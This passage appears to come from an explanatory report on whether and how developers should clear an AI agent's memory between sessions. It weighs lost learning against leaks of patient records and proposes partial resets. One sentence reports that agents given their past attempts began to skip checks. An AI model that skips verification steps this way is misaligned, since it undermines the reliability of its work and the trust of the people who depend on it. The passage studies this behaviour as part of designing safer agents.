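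The main drawback of clearing the context is that the agent loses what it has learned. In the task streams that Mirtaheri and colleagues studied, keeping past attempts raised the agent's success rate by 20.6 percentage points. Over 100,000 such sessions, clearing the context each time would mean about 20,600 fewer successes. If it also prevented the 600 failures in the earlier example, the developer would lose about 34 successes for each failure prevented. That would not be worthwhile if a failure meant a badly formatted report, but it might be if a failure meant a leaked medical record. The success rates come from one small model and the 600 failures from an invented example, so developers would have to measure both for their own agent.

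Clearing the context every 50 sessions instead of every session would keep some of what the agent learns. It would also limit each history to 50 sessions, so a tester could run complete sequences from one reset to the next. It wouldn't prevent effects that build up within a few tasks, as they did in the coding stream.

A developer can also choose what to clear according to what the tasks share. An assistant in a medical practice rarely needs one patient's notes to answer another patient, so separating its memory by patient would prevent many leaks while losing little useful information. A coding agent that works on the same program every day would lose much more from a reset. The developer might keep the agent's notes on how the program works but discard its records of how it finished earlier tasks, since the agents in the task streams also began to skip checks when they could see their past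 attempts. The developer could test whether the notes alone would preserve most of the gain by branching from the same saved session with and without the discarded records.
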